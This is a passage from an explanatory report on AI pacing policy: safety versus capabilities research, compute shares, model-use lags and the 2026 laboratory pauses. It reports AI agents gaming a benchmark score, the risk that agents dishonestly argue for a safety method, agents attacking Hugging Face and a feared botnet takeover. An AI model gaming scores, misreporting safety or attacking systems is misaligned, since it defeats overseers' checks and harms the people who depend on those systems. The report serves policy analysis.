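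Bowkis and colleagues explain that even if the agents are honest, automated alignment research could look convincing but contain an error that neither people nor agents notice. The developers would then wrongly conclude that their next system is safe. This is worse than failing to find a solution, because the developers would at least know about that failure. The two experiments provide little evidence on how often such errors would go unnoticed, because a fixed test catches many that would otherwise be missed.

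Some agents in the August study tried to get around the scoring by resubmitting an unchanged method so that random variation might raise its score, or by building training data to imitate the benchmark. Chen and colleagues had clear rules and a record of every attempt, which made this misconduct easier to detect. It would be harder to tell whether an agent had dishonestly argued that a safety method would work on a future system.

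The choice of problems could also bias a direct comparison between the two fields. In the earlier example, assistants sped up only the work that is easy to check. An experiment limited to such tasks would measure a fivefold speed-up in both fields, even though capabilities researchers' total output would rise much more because more of their work is easy to check.

A better experiment would use safety problems whose answers the organisers know but the researchers can't check while they work. Chan and colleagues mention studies in which one team hides an objective in a language model and another team tries to find it. If the organisers gave an AI assistant to a random half of the investigating teams, they could measure how much sooner those teams found the objective, and how often each group confidently gave a wrong answer. This would test judgment as well as engineering, although a planted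 objective may be easier to find than one that arose by accident in training.

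## Slowing capabilities research without slowing safety research

Premise 5 is that withholding AI assistance from capabilities researchers, or redirecting it to safety researchers, would be better than supplying it to everyone. The effect of withholding an assistant depends on what those capabilities researchers would use instead.

### What one company's refusal changes

Suppose a company's assistant makes its customers' capabilities research 1.4 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the next best assistant makes it 1.35 times as fast. If the company refuses these customers for a year, they switch to the other product. In that year they do work that would take 16.2 months without AI, instead of 16.8, and they make up the difference in about two weeks. If nobody would sell them an assistant, they would do only 12 months' worth, a loss of 4.8.

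The refusal also does not affect the frontier laboratories, which use their own models. It mostly restricts developers behind the frontier, who can download open-weight models that trail the best closed ones by about four months.

The replaceability argument holds that speeding up capabilities research does little harm if others would soon do the same work. Paul Christiano used it to defend his work on human feedback. Rohin Shah, in the comments on Conjecture's post, pointed out that the argument shows only that the harm is small. It doesn't give anyone a reason to do capabilities research for its own sake.

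Conjecture replies that if every alignment researcher reasoned this way, their small accelerations would quickly add up. The same is true of companies. If five companies sell nearly equal assistants, each can truthfully say that its own refusal would delay capabilities researchers by only about two weeks, so all five keep selling. If all five refused, the delay could be almost five months. Replaceability therefore limits what one company's refusal can be expected to achieve, but it is a poor objection to a rule that binds every company.

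Conjecture also asks for unusually strong evidence before anyone advances capabilities for the sake of safety. People can gain money and prestige by finding arguments for doing so, and a single group can act on a bad argument without asking anyone else. Shah doubted that these incentives have much effect on safety researchers, who often feel uneasy about contributing to the danger and face social pressure not to. Conjecture's warning seems more relevant to a company that sells an assistant.

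### Whether a later start brings a faster jump

An overhang is the gap between what developers could do with existing chips and methods and what they have done so far. Christiano argued that if researchers had avoided human feedback, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt, with less warning.

Conjecture answered that closing an overhang means discovering capabilities sooner, which also brings the danger closer. Because nobody has a theory of which capabilities are safe in which models, Conjecture compared each advance to rolling a die that gets more heavily weighted against us. Shah replied that fewer surprises are still a benefit, and that people have to weigh it against the lost time. Another commenter thought that closing an overhang early is clearly good only if somebody would almost certainly close it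 anyway, and if closing it early doesn't attract more money or lead to further discoveries. ChatGPT clearly didn't meet the second condition.

Gan models how a laboratory divides its compute during a future period that starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top experts at nearly all intellectual work. In the model, the laboratory's compute doubles every six months, so after a year's pause it has four times as much and does capabilities research twice as fast.

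Even if safety research achieves nothing during that year, a pause at the start reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 70 percent. The laboratory moves through the later, more dangerous stages faster, so it spends less time exposed to each. But a pause that starts after about month 13 increases the risk, because the laboratory then spends the year with an already dangerous model. Gan assumes that an advance is equally dangerous at any speed. If sudden advances are more dangerous, even an early pause could increase the risk.

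### Keeping tools and models for safety researchers

People who build a safety tool can choose to share it only with a trusted group, an option the Cyborgism proposal considered. This requires no government action, but the builders have to know who has the tool and what they use it for. The tool's methods can leak when a member changes jobs or publishes results that reveal how it works, or when safety researchers share an office with capabilities researchers at the same laboratory. Secrecy is most useful for specialised tools, since capabilities researchers can easily buy a general-purpose assistant elsewhere.

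A laboratory could also use each new model for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities. This would require checking how staff use the model during that month. If the new model makes research 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the old one 1.4 times, each safety researcher would get about nine more days' worth of unaided work done that month than a capabilities researcher. These gains could add up over successive models, since Anthropic finished training three in about four months in 2026.

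Some of this benefit would spread to capabilities researchers, who could copy what their safety colleagues learned about how best to use the model. Safety teams outside the laboratory would gain nothing unless it gave them access too. Anthropic already restricts what its staff do with new models, but only for the first 14 days.

Companies that sell access to their models often forbid customers from using them to build competing models. To enforce this, a company has to distinguish such work from ordinary coding requests, and a rival can hide the work by spreading it across many accounts. The rule is also poorly suited to the purpose of premise 5, because it applies to competitors whether or not they are reckless and doesn't restrict the company's own capabilities research. Technical limits can also hinder safety researchers, as Anthropic's limits on Claude Fable 5 did.

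### Rules for how laboratories use compute and models

A government would probably have to impose stronger measures. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes requiring laboratories to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research. That would leave at most 5 percent for capabilities research, but they could still earn money from their existing models.

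Auditors with extensive access to the company would check how it used its compute. Most projects mix safety and capabilities research, so the auditors would have trouble telling the two apart. Instead, the company would have to publish the code and results from its safety compute, with limited exceptions, and the auditors would check that it had. A company that secretly used this compute for capabilities research would pay the whole cost but share the benefits with its competitors.

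Companies could get around these rules in several ways. A company could have a customer generate training data and buy it back, or train on its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would ban both. Engineers could also keep making existing models cheaper to run. And a company might keep its best code out of safety experiments to avoid publishing it, which would make the results less relevant to its real systems. The group therefore suggests starting with a safety share of about 5 percent and raising it once the publication rules work.

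The group assumes that safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would. The effective share for capabilities is then 10 percent, compared with 50 percent in Gan's model at full speed. Because that model has diminishing returns, this fivefold cut slows capabilities research by a factor of only about 2.2. Safety research's share of compute rises from its usual 5 percent to 25 percent, which makes it about 1.6 times as fast. These figures are rough, but the measure does slow capabilities research and speed up safety research.

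*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute that researchers used to develop 36 innovations behind two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The analysis suggests that limits on compute wouldn't be enough by themselves to slow capabilities research, because a laboratory could still make progress with little compute. But compute use roughly doubled each year among the innovations that required a lot of it, so a fixed limit would rule out more of them over time.

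As an alternative to minimum shares, the AI Futures Project proposes that laboratories use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule targets AI assistance more directly than any other government measure in the proposal. In October 2026, it would have limited researchers to models that finished training in January or earlier. In February 2026, Claude led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's research.

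The lag matters most when models improve quickly, so people who doubt that AI research will accelerate much have less reason to oppose the lag. The public would also get new models before the laboratory's own researchers could use them, which would largely remove the advantage of internal use.

To enforce the lag, auditors would have to examine what a model does and decide whether it counts as AI research. A researcher could get help from a new model and call it testing. If the rule exempted safety research, people could label capabilities work as safety research, but without an exemption the rule would slow safety research too. One possible solution is to combine the lag with a minimum share of the company's compute for published safety research, and forbid safety research on the rest.

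### When a cap on risk and a limit on delay can both hold

The AI Futures Project would ideally limit risk directly. Third-party assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's risk, and the government might allow, for example, a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. A company could then keep its pace if it used a safer design. But assessors would have to rely on judgment rather than measurement. Companies would press them to be lenient, and a hostile government could use them against a company it disliked.

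Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both a cap on monthly risk and a limit on delay, which is needed because a rival might otherwise take the lead. In the model, the danger at any time is

(danger of running the current model + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−S),

where S is the amount of safety knowledge. The danger halves each time S increases by about 0.69.

In Gan's scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed, and the regulator allows 12 months of delay. Just running the final model without any safety knowledge would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes just under three months if the laboratory uses all its compute for safety, so the safety research takes at least 17.2 months.

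This fits within the 30 months available. But if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, it doesn't fit, and no rule can ensure that both promises are kept. The regulator therefore can't guarantee anything without evidence that safety research meets a minimum level of productivity.

Gan describes a policy that works if productivity is at least 0.69 times the assumed level. The laboratory spends a year entirely on safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. By then it has four times as much compute, so capabilities research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety.

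The table compares this policy with two cheaper versions. Productivity is relative to Gan's assumed level.

| Policy | Lowest productivity at which it works | Services lost over five years | Services lost over two years | Chance of catastrophe at the assumed productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year of safety research, then all spare compute for safety | 0.69 | 13% | 100% | 2% |
| The cheapest version that works at the assumed productivity, with 7.5 months of safety research first | 1.00 | 4.1% | 52% | 8% |
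| A year of safety research, then the usual 5 percent for safety | 1.08 | 4.7% | 51% | 9%, but it breaks the cap |

If productivity is only 0.69, the first policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the main scenario. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services and get nothing for the first 30 months. Few companies could survive that without outside money, and Gan leaves open whether a laboratory would comply.

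Gan's inputs are judgements. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the year of delay come from the AI Futures Project. Gan derives the productivity of safety research from the group's guess that good risk assessment could reduce the 75 percent to about 40 percent. Gan also cites forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent. A lower starting risk wouldn't change the productivity thresholds, because Gan lowers the cap along with it. But if half of what researchers learn from early models stops being useful by the end, the first policy no longer works at the assumed productivity.

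In the model, slowing down can also do harm. If safety research achieves nothing, minimum compute shares raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory spends longer with each dangerous model. A 21-month lag on research models, which Gan chose to cause the same delay, raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the extra time comes late. Slowing capabilities research therefore helps in this model only if safety researchers make good use of the time.

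### Amodei's case for pacing

In his September essay, Amodei gives two reasons to slow down. AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it helps build its successors, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

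Dario Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or cyberattacks. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, so he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he would also spend the time on interpretability, on testing, and on running AI development more carefully.

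Gan's model partly supports this view of timing. If safety research is equally productive throughout, the best time to start a year's pause is at the beginning. If its productivity triples as models improve, and half of the early knowledge becomes useless, the best time to start is about nine months in. But the later start reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 30 percent to 27 percent, so waiting for better models helps little even in that case.

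Amodei proposes three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each laboratory with the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian countries. He wants training to continue, but with enough time to make each model safe. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that he also wants democracies to keep as large a lead as possible, so that they can slow down.

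Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Elon Musk agreed with Amodei but named no policy. Over the summer, 1,224 employees of frontier companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support the development of tools for pacing AI. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi stresses that they asked for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now.

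### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic had already interrupted some of their work. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release, and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

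OpenAI's pause from 20 September to 1 October was broader, covering training, evaluation and any tool use by its most capable models, with some exceptions. Evaluation is safety research, so this pause and Anthropic's August one stopped some safety work too. That may have been sensible when the evaluations themselves were dangerous, but it differs from the recommendation in premise 5.

Anthropic came closer to slowing only capabilities research in November, when it decided to delay its next training run and move staff to alignment and security. Its later pause on new frontier releases is less relevant, because staff can still do research with unreleased models. All these pauses lasted weeks, while Amodei hopes to gain a year or two.

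### Why others oppose pacing

According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

The AI Futures Project replies that America could slow down for a while and stay ahead. It puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and methods. American laboratories are also poorly protected against theft by governments, so racing ahead might give China better models to steal. If China came close to taking the lead, America could speed up again.

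Karpf (2026) objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to sell shares. He thinks Amodei is sincere but doesn't trust the industry to regulate itself. Bank supervisors can work inside banks because the law requires it and the government can impose heavy fines. Evaluators without such backing would work beside much better-paid Anthropic employees and eventually apply for jobs there. This is a serious problem for every measure that relies on auditors, though less so if a government appoints and pays them.

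Part of the disagreement is about how fast AI will develop without restrictions. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi argues that most signatories of the staff letter want AI to progress at least as fast as the letter's opponents do. The signatories mainly want to prevent a far greater acceleration that many opponents don't expect.

Amodei's second essay moved the debate towards legislation. According to the blog thezvi in December, the essay lists five elements that any effective AI law should include and opposes a broad federal ban on state AI laws. The blog's main criticism is that Amodei assumes careful management and moderate caution can make the risks acceptably small. If they can't, even a well-enforced version of his plan would not be enough.

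The AI Futures Project believes that the US government could require pacing almost immediately. A reader disputes this in a comment on the project's post, saying that nobody has used the existing laws to slow a technology and that writing a rule routinely takes 12 to 24 months, after which companies can sue. A comment is weak evidence about the law, but if the reader is right, a rule begun in December 2026 would take effect in December 2027 at the earliest. That delay would matter because members of the AI Futures Project give median dates from 2027 to 2030 for AI that fully automates software engineering.
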